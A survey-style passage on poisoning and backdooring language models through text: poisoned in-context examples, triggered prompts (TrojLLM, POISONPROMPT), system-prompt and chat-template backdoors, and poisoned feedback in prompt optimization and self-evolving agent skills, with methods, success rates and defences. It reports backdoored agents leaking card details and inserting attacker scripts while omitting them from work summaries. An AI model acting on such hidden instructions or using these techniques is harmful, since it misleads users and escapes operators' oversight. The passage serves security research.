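Ren and colleagues' defence adds clean examples to the prompt. They assume that the model infers both the real task and the attacker's rule from the examples. If R is the ratio of the real task's probability to that of the attacker's rule, they derive an upper limit on the attack's chance of success:

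P(success) ≤ 1 / (1 + R).

Every clean example that fits the real task better than it fits the attacker's rule raises R. The limit is 50% at R = 1 and 10% at R = 9. The defence chooses half of the new examples because they are similar to the existing prompt and half because the model predicts their labels with high confidence.

This lowered attack success rates by 29.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for ONION. It worked poorly on OPT-66B, where the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 68.6%.

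Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, whereas in Ren and colleagues' experiments they weakened it. The two results are compatible because Ren and colleagues' poisoned prompts already contained clean examples for contrast, so adding more mainly diluted the poison. Clarke and colleagues also saw this pattern in one of their experiments with a fixed amount of data, where the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and weaker at lower shares.

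Ren and colleagues' defence also requires trusted, labelled examples. A user who has these could simply put them in the prompt instead of a stranger's examples.

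## Poisoned text prompts and system prompts

An attacker can poison the instructions in a text prompt as well as its examples. This requires no access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. The drawback for the attacker is that the victim can read the prompt.

*TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of a poisoned text prompt. The attacker has 16 labelled examples per class and can send texts to a model and see the probability of each label. The attacker uses this access and the examples to find a prompt for a common classification task and a matching trigger, then uploads the prompt to a prompt-sharing site. Anyone who uses the prompt gets a classifier that works normally unless the trigger appears.

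### Searching for the prompt before the trigger

The attacker wants the prompt p and trigger t that maximise

Σ R(f(p, x), y) + Σ R(f(p, x + t), y\*),

where f is the model's answer for text x, y is the correct label and y\* is the attacker's. The reward R is high when the model clearly prefers the label that the attacker wants it to give. The first sum covers ordinary texts and the second covers texts with the trigger.

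PPT, Du and colleagues' attack on soft prompts, has much the same goal, but it relies on gradient descent. That doesn't work here, because a text prompt consists of whole tokens and the attacker can't see inside the model. Xue and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. A small language model proposes a phrase one token at a time, gets a reward for the finished phrase, and learns to propose phrases that earn more. The reward depends on the gap

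d = P(wanted label) − P(most probable other label),

which they multiply by 200 if it is positive and by 180 if it is negative. If the wanted label has a probability of 0.7 and the only other label 0.3, the reward is 0.4 × 200 = 80.

The order of the search made a large difference. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, in percent.

| What the attacker searches for | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: attack success | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: attack success |
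|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trigger together | 76.1 | 52.9 | 58.3 | 27.4 |
| Prompt only, for a fixed rare trigger | 47.3 | 98.1 | 26.1 | 93.9 |
| Accurate prompt first, then trigger | 91.9 | 93.7 | 80.4 | 94.2 |
| The same, then extra prompt tokens | 93.7 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 98.6 |

Searching for the prompt and the trigger together produced a poor classifier and hardly any backdoor. There are too many combinations to try, and a change that helps the attack often hurts accuracy. With a fixed trigger, accuracy was no better than guessing, apparently because the search settled on prompts that make the model assign the attacker's label to almost every text.

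TrojLLM avoids this conflict by first finding the most accurate prompt it can, ignoring triggers, and then keeping that prompt fixed while it searches for a trigger. This second search can't lower clean accuracy, because ordinary texts don't contain the trigger. Finally, the attacker adds a few tokens to the prompt to strengthen the trigger's effect. The attacker keeps the original tokens because replacing even one can ruin both the classifier and the trigger.

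The attack success rates in the table probably include texts that already had the attacker's label, since the 52.9% and 27.4% in the first row are close to what a failed attack would then score. If so, the final 96.7% on SST-2 means the trigger worked on about 93% of the texts that didn't already have that label.

### How much of TrojLLM is in the prompt

Most of TrojLLM's strength comes from the trigger. On AG News with a clean prompt, triggers of one, two and three tokens succeeded 40.8%, 70.3% and 94.2% of the time. Adding two poisoned tokens to the prompt raised these figures to 61.3%, 94.4% and 98.6%, so poisoning the prompt mainly allows a shorter trigger. Like AToP, TrojLLM is therefore largely a search for phrases that mislead an unaltered model, but the attacker tailors the phrase to one known prompt.

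This weakens the defence that Xue and colleagues suggest. They observe that deleting a token from a clean prompt lowers its accuracy a lot, while a poisoned prompt contains added tokens that the task doesn't need. A user could therefore delete tokens one by one and suspect poisoning if accuracy barely changes. But prompts that people write in full sentences also contain many unnecessary words, so the test would flag many harmless prompts. Even if a user removed the two added tokens, a three-token trigger would still work 94.2% of the time.

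The attack also worked on large models. On SST-2, with a one-token trigger, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on GPT-3, 96.8% on GPT-4 and 88.2% on Llama 2. Several of the triggers across the eight models tested were ordinary words of praise, so their meaning may explain part of the effect, as with BadPrompt's triggers. On GPT-3, the poisoned prompt's accuracy on inputs without the trigger was 83.1%, compared with 85.2% for a clean prompt of the same length found by the same method.

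It's less clear why anyone would want these prompts, which are short strings of unrelated words. GPT-4 was 87.9% accurate with one of them, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 92.5% on SST-2 in Xu and Wang's tests. The two studies may have used different test sentences, but a user of a large model could probably do as well by asking for the sentiment in plain English.

Hiding the label probabilities from users would not stop the attack. When Xue and colleagues assigned a probability of 1 to the model's chosen label and 0 to every other label, the average success rate over four models fell only from 94.9% to 93.7%. Prompts and triggers also worked on models other than the one they were found on. Those found on the base version of RoBERTa worked slightly better on the large version, while those found on the large version dropped from 96.7% to 91.9% success on a smaller, compressed version.

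Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) showed in *POISONPROMPT* that an attacker who has the model can use gradients to poison both text prompts and soft prompts with one method. They poisoned 5% of the training data, kept the model frozen, and alternated between optimising the prompt and optimising the trigger. Optimising the two together did work here, perhaps because gradients give much better guidance than rewards alone. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B, and accuracy fell by less than ten points. It was somewhat more successful with soft prompts than with four-token text prompts. For LLaMA on MNLI, an inference task, the success rates were 100% and 93.2% respectively.

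### Editing an application's system prompt

TrojLLM's prompts are used for classification, but most applications now give a general model a system prompt. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) considers an attacker who changes that prompt. A single edit affects every user and every later conversation until someone notices, while a malicious instruction in a web page affects only the requests that include the page.

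Guo and Cai showed that editing a system prompt can have a lasting influence on a model's behaviour without changing its weights. But the attacker needs permission to change the deployed application, or a way to break into it. Someone with that access could do plenty of other damage, such as stealing users' data. Editing the prompt may still appeal to an attacker because the software keeps running normally, and users are likely to blame the model for a wrong answer.

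### Prompts that give wrong answers to chosen questions

An attacker without access to the application can publish a helpful-looking system prompt and wait for developers to copy it. Developers would soon drop a prompt that made the model worse at everything, so Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, designed prompts that produce wrong answers only on a subject the attacker chooses. A question on that subject triggers the attack, so the user doesn't need to type an unusual word.

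Suppose the attacker wants a "history tutor" to give a false answer about one event. Let x₁ stand for different wordings of that question, x₂ for ordinary questions, and y₁ and y₂ for the false and true answers. The attacker looks for the prompt p that minimises

E[−log P(y₁ | p, x₁)] + E[−log P(y₂ | p, x₂)].

The first term is small when the model gives the false answer to the target question, and the second is small when it answers other questions correctly. The prompt must also read fluently and not resemble the target question, so that a reader won't find its subject there.

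The search has two stages, and both need only the model's outputs. In the first, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt, receives an analysis of the questions on which it failed, and writes a better one. The score for each attempt is

S(p) = share of ordinary questions answered correctly − share of target questions without the attacker's answer.

A prompt that answers 16 of 20 ordinary questions correctly and produces the false answer for 7 of 10 target wordings, but not the other 3, scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

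A rewriting model tends to correct the small oddities that can cause another model to answer wrongly, so the second stage puts such oddities back in. It ranks the prompt's words by how much the loss changes when each is missing, then tries small changes to the most important ones, such as a misspelling or a synonym, and keeps those that lower the loss. Pham and Le estimate the total cost at about $2 per target question.

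They optimised each prompt on 10 wordings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on new wordings and 1,000 other questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Any wrong answer to the target question counted as a success for the attacker. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100.

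| Model | Ordinary questions, hand-written prompt | Ordinary questions, poisoned prompt | Target question, hand-written prompt | Target question, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.0 | 33.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 | 66.8 | 96.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 | 44.0 | 100 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 50.3 | 95.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 | 71.4 | 99.3 | 52.4 |
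| GPT-3.5-turbo | 69.2 | 61.0 | 99.6 | 69.5 |

The prompts are clearly selective. On DeepSeek, the score fell by 72 points on the target question and by 8 on other questions. GPT-4o-mini improved slightly on ordinary questions. However, Pham and Le tried only ten target questions on each commercial model. The result for Llama 2 13B is less impressive, since a loss of 18 points on ordinary questions might well put users off. Pham and Le think that changing the model's answer on one subject also disturbs related subjects. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the 1,000 test questions were general trivia and few can have been close to the target.

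Making a model give one particular false answer was harder. Pham and Le tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They optimised the prompts on questions with two options, then also tested them with four options and with free answers. With two options, Qwen2.5 scored 73.0 for the attacker's answer, up from 41.5 with a hand-written prompt. With free answers, it scored 62.2, compared with 58.6 with the hand-written prompt and 48.2 with no system prompt. That gain of less than four points over the hand-written prompt is weak evidence for Pham and Le's interpretation that the optimised prompt changes what the model believes about the subject.

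The commercial models also differed. When choosing between two options, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the attacker's answer 80% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini picked it 42.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Whether readers and filters notice

Reading one of these prompts may not reveal the attack to the victim. In one example from Pham and Le, the poisoned text asks for precise and relevant answers to general-knowledge questions and does not mention the scientist whose nationality the model then gets wrong. It contains a misspelling and an oddly chosen word, but Pham and Le found similar errors in the published system prompts of real AI tools, so a developer might dismiss them. Pham and Le did not test whether people become suspicious.

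The four automatic filters tested, including a grammar check and GPT-5 acting as a judge, each caught less than 7% of PARASITE's prompts. By comparison, GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from ECLIPSE, an older attack that produces gibberish.

Rewriting the prompt before use also gave little protection. When GPT-4o-mini corrected the errors, DeepSeek's score for the attacker's answer in the two-option test fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. A thorough paraphrase lowered Qwen2.5's score from 73.0 to 64.3, still far above the 41.5 of the hand-written prompt. With free answers, both kinds of rewriting roughly halved Qwen2.5's score on ordinary questions. The misspellings evidently help the search find a good prompt, but much of the effect remains without them.

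A developer who writes a new prompt from scratch avoids the problem, whereas a paraphrase still starts from the attacker's text. Writing a new prompt is easy for a quiz assistant, but it would take more work to replace a long prompt that someone has refined over months, which is also the kind people are most likely to copy.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Developers who write their own system prompt may still run a hidden one that came with the model. A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of tokens, with markers that show which parts come from the system prompt, the user and the assistant. A small program called a chat template produces this stream for every request. GGUF, a popular file format for models that people run on their own machines, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

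Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces for conversation m, and let π be the attacker's instruction. The altered template produces

- π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- T(m), otherwise.

When the trigger appears, the attacker's instruction goes before the developer's system prompt, where chat models give it the most weight. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would without the backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't affect clean accuracy. The trigger can be a phrase that users often type, in which case the attacker doesn't need to send the system anything.

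The experiments covered 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions with plausible mistakes. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger appeared, and the wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones. In another, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models included the link 90% of the time on average when it was visible and 81% when it was in a part of the output that a web page wouldn't display. They never included it without the trigger. Results were similar in four programs for running models, since all of them execute the template before the model starts.

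Larger models were often more vulnerable. With the backdoor active, the smallest Llama model answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, and the largest answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions more faithfully also do so with hidden instructions, though they haven't established that this is the cause. Qwen3-4B resisted the attack best, answering 67.6% correctly.

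The consequences are more serious for agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three other trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. When the developer made a routine request, a coding agent with another poisoned model added the attacker's script to a web application and did not mention it in its summary of the work.

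These are small demonstrations, but two benchmarks of agent tasks gave broader results. On AgentDojo, which simulates work such as banking and email, agents using Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's instruction in 60.9% of triggered tasks, compared with 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3 reasons at length before it acts, and it often focused on the user's task or ran out of space before finishing. Whenever the attack succeeded, its reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so an operator reading it could have found the backdoor.

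Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. They typically mark retrieved documents as untrusted, but the template's instruction arrives as part of the system prompt, which the model is supposed to obey. Only one defence made a clear difference. On Agent Security Bench, the second benchmark, it cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

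### Where poisoned templates could spread

Model makers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers convert these into GGUF files, so users are accustomed to downloading such files from strangers. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. The site's security scans did not flag a poisoned model that the researchers uploaded and later deleted. The scans look for malicious code, and a template that only adds a sentence to a conversation contains none.

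Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* adds that an attacker can make a model's web page display a clean template while the download contains a poisoned one. A 2026 conference talk listed by the software security organisation OWASP (2026) similarly warns that copied descriptions and clean scan results can give false reassurance. Other formats have the same weakness. Promptfoo's *Covert Template System Backdoor* describes BadTemplate, an attack on models that keep the template in a separate configuration file.

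Evidence of real attacks is scarce. *Canary*, an audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700. The audit names no authors, which makes the count harder to assess, and some of the 24 might be researchers' demonstrations. Even so, the count suggests that template backdoors now exist outside research, though a typical download is very unlikely to contain one.

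The researchers warned two companies in June 2025, and neither promised a fix. Hugging Face did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users are responsible for the models they choose to trust. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in such threats, but the mechanism is simple and the team has released its code for others to check.

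### Compared with a backdoor in the weights

A backdoor in text is much easier to install than one that needs fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues had to train a model on poisoned data and make the backdoor survive the victim's later training. An attacker needs only a text editor to put a backdoor in a template, and it remains if the user fine-tunes the weights but keeps the template. An edited system prompt also affects every user of an application from their next request, whereas an attacker with poisoned weights first has to persuade somebody to install them.

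Removing the poisoned text is just as easy. The operator restores the correct version, and the system is clean without retraining or a search for target vectors. This doesn't undo earlier harm, such as leaked card details or a script in a published web page.

Poisoned text can also outlast the model, since a developer who switches to a newer model leaves behind whatever was in the old weights but may well keep the old system prompt. A plain malicious instruction would probably still work on the new model, but PARASITE's prompts might not, because Pham and Le fitted them to one model at a time.

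### Comparing a prompt with a trusted copy

An application's operator can check its own system prompt for tampering because it has a trusted text to compare the prompt with. After reviewing the text, the operator can store its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and have the software refuse to run any other version. Version control, which records each change and who made it, would help the operator find out who altered the prompt and restore the last good text. Guo and Cai recommend signatures, checksums and audits for this purpose, though they did not test them. An attacker who can edit both the prompt and the stored hash would defeat a simple hash check. A digital signature is harder to get around if the signing key is on a different machine.

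These defenses don't help with a prompt that was malicious from the start. A signature on one of PARASITE's prompts would prove only that the attacker wrote it. The developer could instead ask the model sensitive questions with and without the borrowed prompt and look for answers that change. To choose the questions, the developer has to guess roughly what the attacker is interested in, which is easier when the model is a medical assistant than when it is a general one.

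A chat template can be compared with the version that the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a downloaded file, compares its hash with the original's and shows any added lines. A company could run it automatically before putting a model into service. The tool has to examine the file itself, since the web page may show a different template. The main difficulty is that many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and the tool would flag these changes too.

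A scanner could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as a condition on the user's words that leads to a new system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that such rules would have caught the poisoned files in their tests, but that an attacker could disguise the code to avoid them. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that platforms enforce signing and adopt a common trust standard for model files. This would help users tell an official file from a stranger's copy, but volunteers would still convert most models.

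Reading the templates may be the most practical option. The 1.8 million files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a small team to review by hand and publish a list of safe ones. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* likewise argues that anyone who reads a template can spot the added logic, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security. It is harder to approve system prompts that software keeps rewriting to improve them, because the approved version soon goes out of date and an attacker may be able to influence the rewriting.

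## Poisoned feedback in automatic prompt optimization

In automatic prompt optimization, a language model rewrites a prompt based on how well it performed. The developer supplies example tasks and a way to score the answers, and software repeats the process many times. Some AI agents revise their skills, which are written instructions for one kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets, in the same way. The process changes only the text, not the model's weights. Because the tasks and scores guide these changes, an attacker who can corrupt either one can influence the text without access to the model or the prompt.

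In this attack, the developer unknowingly runs the prompt search on material that someone else has corrupted, whereas in TrojLLM the attacker runs the search and publishes the resulting prompt.

### One round of optimization

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe a system that improves a single skill document. Suppose a company uses it for an agent that edits spreadsheets. One round goes as follows:

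1. The agent runs a batch of training tasks with the current document in its prompt.
2. Software scores each result from 0 to 1, usually by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. A second model, the optimizer, reflects on the records of failures and successes and looks for recurring mistakes, such as answers in the wrong format.
4. The optimizer rewrites the document by adding, deleting or replacing a few passages. If it has more ideas than the round allows, it ranks them and drops the rest.
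5. The agent validates the new version on separate tasks that the optimizer has not seen.
6. The system keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the old one.

If r(s, x) is the score on task x with document s, the new document s′ replaces s when

(1/n) Σ r(s′, x) > (1/n) Σ r(s, x),

where the sums run over the n validation tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of real spreadsheet problems, this process raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8 with no skill document to 80.7. The finished documents are only about 300 to 2,000 tokens long.

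Yang and colleagues modelled prompt optimization on neural network training. The document corresponds to the weights, the proposed edits to the gradient, and the limit on edits to the learning rate. Poisoning also works as it does in training. A false reference answer makes a good result look like a mistake, so the optimizer writes advice to prevent that result. If the validation answers are also false, the advice can raise the score used to choose which version to keep.

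### Harmful queries and false scores

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, compared an attacker who submits harmful queries with one who tampers with the scores. They started with a one-line system prompt asking for a helpful assistant and optimized it over 50 steps with TextGrad, a tool that revises text using written criticism. GPT-4.1 answered the queries and rewrote the prompt. They used 100 queries for training and 300 for testing, all from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

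The attack success rate is the share of test requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier. The table gives this rate in percent for the starting prompt and for the worst prompt that appeared during optimization.

| Score given to the optimizer | Training queries | Starting prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmful | 7 | 5 |
| Correctness | Harmful | 8 | 27 |
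| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | Harmful | 7 | 54 |
| Helpfulness | Harmful, with fake scores | 7 | 30 |
| Correctness | Harmful, with fake scores | 8 | 56 |
| Helpfulness | 10% harmful, with fake scores | 8 | 18 |

Harmful queries alone made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to refuse such requests, apparently because the model that scored helpfulness also gave harmless answers higher scores. When Zhao and colleagues scored correctness instead, the rate rose to 27%, even without tampering with the scores. Harmful queries alone can therefore make a system less safe when the score doesn't measure safety.

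Replacing the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score did far more damage. Trace, an optimizer that works quite differently from TextGrad, gave almost the same result (53%). This is close to a worst case, since the optimizer was rewarded for exactly what the test measured. An attacker would need to control the scoring service or the people who rate the answers.

The fake-score attack needs no such control. The attacker adds a fake score to each query, high for requests likely to produce harmful answers and low for the others. Because the optimizer reads queries and real scores in one block of text, it can mistake the fake scores for real ones.

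A real attacker would rarely supply all of the training queries, so the result with 10% harmful queries is the most realistic. But it's hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues give no result for the same mixture without fake scores. The optimizer may have written fewer safety instructions just because fewer queries were harmful. Measuring the worst of 50 prompts also makes every attack look stronger than it would if a developer had stopped at a better prompt.

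Zhao and colleagues' defence puts markers around each query so that the optimizer can tell where it ends. This lowered the worst rate from 30% to 15% and returned the helpfulness score to normal. The defence adds almost no overhead, but it can't help if the scores themselves are false. For that case, they suggest using several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, but they did not test this.

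### From a false answer to a written rule

Many developers take their training tasks from public datasets that strangers can contribute to. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee et al., 2026) studies an attacker who adds poisoned questions to such a dataset. Each poisoned question begins with a short code, the trigger, and has the same meaningless phrase as its reference answer, so an agent that answers the question properly scores zero. After several such failures, the optimizer may infer that questions with the trigger should be answered with the phrase.

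The main experiment used Yang and colleagues' optimizer, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the optimizer model. The task was SearchQA, in which the agent answers trivia questions from search results. Of the 400 training questions, 30% had false answers, while all 100 validation questions were clean.

In all three runs, the finished document contained the attacker's rule. The agent gave the attacker's phrase on all 200 test questions with the trigger and on none of the 200 without it. Koh and colleagues had a comparable clean run for only one of the three. In that comparison, the agent answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned document and 171 with the clean one.

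The attacker doesn't control how the optimizer words the rule, and the wording affects which codes trigger it. One document tied the phrase to the exact code in the training data, and similar codes almost never triggered it. Another extended the rule to every code of the same type, and two codes that the agent had never seen triggered the phrase every time.

Koh and colleagues tracked the rule through each stage to find out where attacks fail. For an attack to succeed, the optimizer must detect the pattern and record it with the exact answer. The edit must then get through merging and ranking, enter a new version of the document, pass validation and remain until the end, and the agent must follow it.

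They tested four pairings of trigger and answer, each in one run with the same random seed. The optimizer detected the trigger in every run, but the final document kept the attacker's exact answer only when that answer resembled the trigger. When the answer was an unrelated code, two of the final documents included the trigger but not what to output, which makes the rule useless to the attacker. In the remaining run, the optimizer wrote a complete rule, but it failed validation.

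A single seed can show where a rule may get lost, but it isn't enough to determine which pairing works best. When Koh and colleagues checked the final documents from two more seeds, a pairing that had lost its answer in the traced run kept it in one of them.

### What clean validation questions can stop

In a smaller experiment with 100 training questions, 10 of them poisoned, validation on clean questions kept the backdoor out of the document. The optimizer wrote the complete rule several times, but no version containing it scored higher than the current document. None of the validation questions contained the trigger, so including the rule couldn't raise the score.

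Koh and colleagues then poisoned 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation questions in the same way. In all three cases, the system adopted the rule and kept it. With 10 poisoned questions, the winning version scored 77, against 70 for the document it replaced. It gave the attacker's phrase on all 10 poisoned questions and answered 67 of the 90 clean ones correctly. If the old document got no points on the poisoned questions, which seems likely, it answered 70 of the clean ones correctly. In that case, the new version was slightly worse at the real task and won only because of the poisoned questions.

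These four results each come from a single run, so they don't establish that 5% is enough or that clean validation is safe. In the main experiment, the rule passed clean validation all three times. Other single runs with clean validation were inconsistent, as the attack succeeded with 5 of 50 questions poisoned but failed with 20 of 200.

A useless rule can pass clean validation because the system accepts or rejects all of a round's edits together. Koh and colleagues showed this with 40 validation questions that the agent answered inconsistently. Adding a cleaned-up version of the backdoor rule left the average score at 17.0%. Adding a helpful edit instead raised it to 37.3%, and adding both raised it to 37.8%. Because of the helpful edit, the document with both passed validation in all ten trials.

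Testing each edit separately, as Koh and colleagues suggest, would remove this cover, but it would require more runs, and chance could still affect the results. In the same test, the unchanged document "passed" in three of ten trials because its score varied between trials. They chose these questions for their inconsistency, so an ordinary validation set should be less noisy, but an edit that does nothing could still pass by chance.

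Validation also depends on what the score rewards. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a test of the same optimizer in which the score counted completing a harmful task as success. Validation with such a score can select harmful edits instead of blocking them.

### Why the spreadsheet attack failed

Koh and colleagues tried the same attack on SpreadsheetBench. The false reference files contained an extra phrase in one cell, which the agent was supposed to learn to write there whenever the trigger appeared, while still completing the real task. They poisoned 20 of the 80 training tasks. None of the three finished documents contained the exact rule, and the agent never wrote the phrase in 120 tests with the trigger. Also poisoning a quarter of the validation tasks didn't get the rule into the document.

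Each of the 144 groups of records that contained poison included the trigger, the phrase and the cell, so the optimizer had all the information it needed to state the attacker's rule. But it was instructed to write general advice and leave out specific values such as cell addresses, which made its version of the rule too vague to follow.

When Koh and colleagues changed that instruction to allow values that recur across several files, the optimizer wrote the exact rule in all three runs. In two of them, the limit on edits kept the rule out of the document because the optimizer ranked other changes higher. In the third, there were so few edits that the optimizer skipped the ranking, and the rule entered the document and passed validation. It worked in 32 of 40 tests, and in 21 of those 32 the agent also completed the real task.

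These later results show where the attack had failed, but they don't count as successful attacks because the researchers altered the victim's system. The two limits are meant to improve the advice, not to provide security. An attacker might get past them with different wording, and a stricter ban on specific values could remove rules the agent needs. The trivia optimizer had a similar instruction against specific values and still wrote the attacker's rule, so the instruction alone doesn't reliably prevent a backdoor.

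### Agents that write their own skills

A self-improving agent can turn the tasks it completes into skills, which gives ordinary users a way to poison it. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) assume an attacker who can only submit tasks. Each poisoned task includes examples showing that an extra action is correct when a trigger is present and wrong otherwise, and asks the agent to state this rule before acting. The agent's record of the task then contains a clear rule, which the system may copy into a skill.

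With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on about 70% of triggered tasks on average, counting only those in which the agent also completed the real task. With the weaker Qwen3-VL, it succeeded on 45.6% to 51.1%. The ability to draw general lessons from examples also seems to help the attacker. Five later rounds of learning from clean tasks didn't noticeably weaken the backdoor.

Koh and colleagues tested a version of this attack on spreadsheets, and none of their 120 attempts succeeded. They describe adding a direct request to each task, without the contrasting examples. Luo and colleagues had found that such examples matter a great deal, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

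Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, automated the search for a poisoned task that works. Their attack, BadEvolve, adds 20 poisoned tasks to a training set of 40 or 50 clean ones. The attacker writes the tasks and their reference answers but can't see the victim's skills. The attacker therefore practises on a copy of the system. After each attempt, a language model checks whether

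- the rule got into a skill
- the agent loaded that skill
- the agent followed the rule
- the rule had the intended effect.

The attack then rewrites the poisoned instruction to fix the stage that failed. If a change makes things worse, the attack goes back to the previous version and records what went wrong. An attacker who sees only the final success rate can't tell whether a rule never got into a skill or the agent ignored it.

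Lin and colleagues tested four systems for learning skills on spreadsheets, questions about Wikipedia tables and questions about US Treasury documents, with Kimi-K2.5 as the victim's model. In the easier version of the attack, the agent had to add text or data chosen by the attacker but could still answer correctly. This attack worked on an average of 79.6% of triggered tasks, compared with 37.6% for Luo and colleagues' method. Accuracy without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points.

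Making the agent give wrong answers was harder. On the table questions, with a system called A-Evolve, the trigger caused Kimi-K2.5 to miss 80.0% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to miss 54.1%. With another system, Trace2Skill, Kimi-K2.5 missed 34.0% of such questions.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. When Lin and colleagues prepared the tasks on three other models, the attack on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 84.6% of the time on average, compared with about 82% in the same four settings when they prepared the tasks on Kimi-K2.5. This difference doesn't show that preparing on another model works better, because each underlying figure is an average over only three training runs. Many of these figures are close to 67% or 100%, as one would expect if the rule either worked fully or failed completely in each run. The attacker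 also used the same skill-learning system as the victim and had the victim's clean training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack transfers to an unknown system.

Lin and colleagues tested no separate defences, but one of the four systems already rejected edits that lowered the score on clean held-out tasks. This system is also called SkillOpt but is not Yang and colleagues' system. The attack averaged 84% against it, slightly more than against the other three. A rule that adds text to a correct answer doesn't lower the score, so the check doesn't reject it.

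### Compared with poisoned fine-tuning data

A poisoned optimizer produces a page or two of readable text rather than changing a model's weights, as poisoned fine-tuning data does. Like a poisoned system prompt, this text is easy to clean. When Koh and colleagues deleted the malicious rule from one of their trivia documents, the attack's success fell from 200 out of 200 to zero, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change.

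Fine-tuning also seems to need a smaller share of poisoned data than prompt optimization does. Sun and colleagues' ten poisoned examples made up about 1% of their fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar finding for training on human ratings, where poisoning about 1% of the feedback doubled a model's toxicity when trigger words appeared. In Koh and colleagues' trivia tests, the attack succeeded in every run only when at least 20% of the training questions were poisoned. This is probably because fine-tuning adjusts the weights a little for every example, while the prompt optimizer makes only a few edits per round and favours patterns that recur. Prompt optimization uses much smaller datasets, though, so an attacker may still need to poison only five or ten examples.

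Reading the document helps only if the reader recognises the attacker's rule. One of BadEvolve's rules was to calculate the answer as usual and then "advance" the result by one if the table's caption contained a certain kind of reference. The agent correctly added 11 and 13 and then answered 25. A careful reader would probably question that step, but it looks like part of a calculation rather than an order to lie. The attack found such wording by trial and error. In another case, the optimizer kept dropping the attacker's rule as a formatting matter until BadEvolve presented it as a step in reading the table. The attack's success rate in the attacker's tests then rose from 40% to almost 80%.

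Automated reviewers can miss these rules too. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent records of harmful work described as routine jobs such as backups. A language model flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that the agent derived from them. The 65 records produced 264 skills, some of which may have been harmless, so the drop probably overstates how much the rewriting hid. But the harmless-sounding names and descriptions clearly mattered. In a sample of 30 skills, the reviewer flagged 36.7% when it saw only the instructions and 10.0% when it also saw the names and descriptions.

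In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) attack without malicious records. They select successful jobs in which some behaviour was appropriate and add notes crediting that behaviour for the success, so that the agent learns to use it where it does harm. They report that the attack succeeds 95.7% of the time. Two earlier attacks, one of them by Ying and colleagues, produced the complete harmful skill in only 3 of 36 attempts, mostly because the system rejected the records.

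Deleting the poisoned data is also not enough to undo the damage. In Ying and colleagues' tests, 10 of 25 tasks led the agent to a harmful skill, and 8 still did after the researchers deleted the original records. Harmful skills can multiply too. In *EVOMAL* (2026), coding agents used planted skills as models for new ones, and their libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker planted. Ying and colleagues recommend recording which data each skill came from, so that an operator who finds a bad record can review everything derived from it.

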